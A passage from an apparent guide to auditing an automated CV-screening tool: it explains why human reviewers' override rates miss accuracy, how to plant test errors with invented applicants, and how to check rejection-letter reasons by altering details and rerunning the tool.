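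The override rate doesn't measure a reviewer's accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 outputs, ten of which are wrong. One reverses nine wrong outputs and one correct one, while the other reverses one wrong output and nine correct ones. Both have an override rate of 10%.

To tell them apart, the auditor can plant the errors herself. She might add ten files in which the tool has missed a qualification plainly stated in the CV, and count how many the reviewer catches. With only ten files, a reviewer who catches nine could have a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the auditor should plant more if she can do it without giving the test away. She should use invented applicants, so that no real person loses a job because of the test. These planted errors measure attention to single files. To test whether a reviewer corrects a bias, the auditor can plant pairs of CVs that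 differ only in a career break and compare how often the reviewer overrules the tool in favour of each.

Time per case is easier to collect. If a reviewer's logged time was usually 20 seconds for CVs that take three minutes to read, the review was probably not meaningful. A long time is weaker evidence of a meaningful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

The auditor can check the reasons in the rejection letters by changing the details they cite and rerunning the same version of the tool. If a letter gives the 14-month gap as a reason, removing the gap should raise the score. She should also change details that the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or postcode. If changing one of those moves the score by ten points, the letter is incomplete, even if everything in it is true. A tool built on a language model may give the same CV slightly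 different scores each time, so she needs to repeat each run and compare averages.

A genuine reason can still fail this test. If the tool rejects anyone who lacks a certificate and anyone who lives more than 50 miles away, it will again reject an applicant with both problems when the auditor corrects only one. The auditor should change both together before reporting that the employer gave a false reason.
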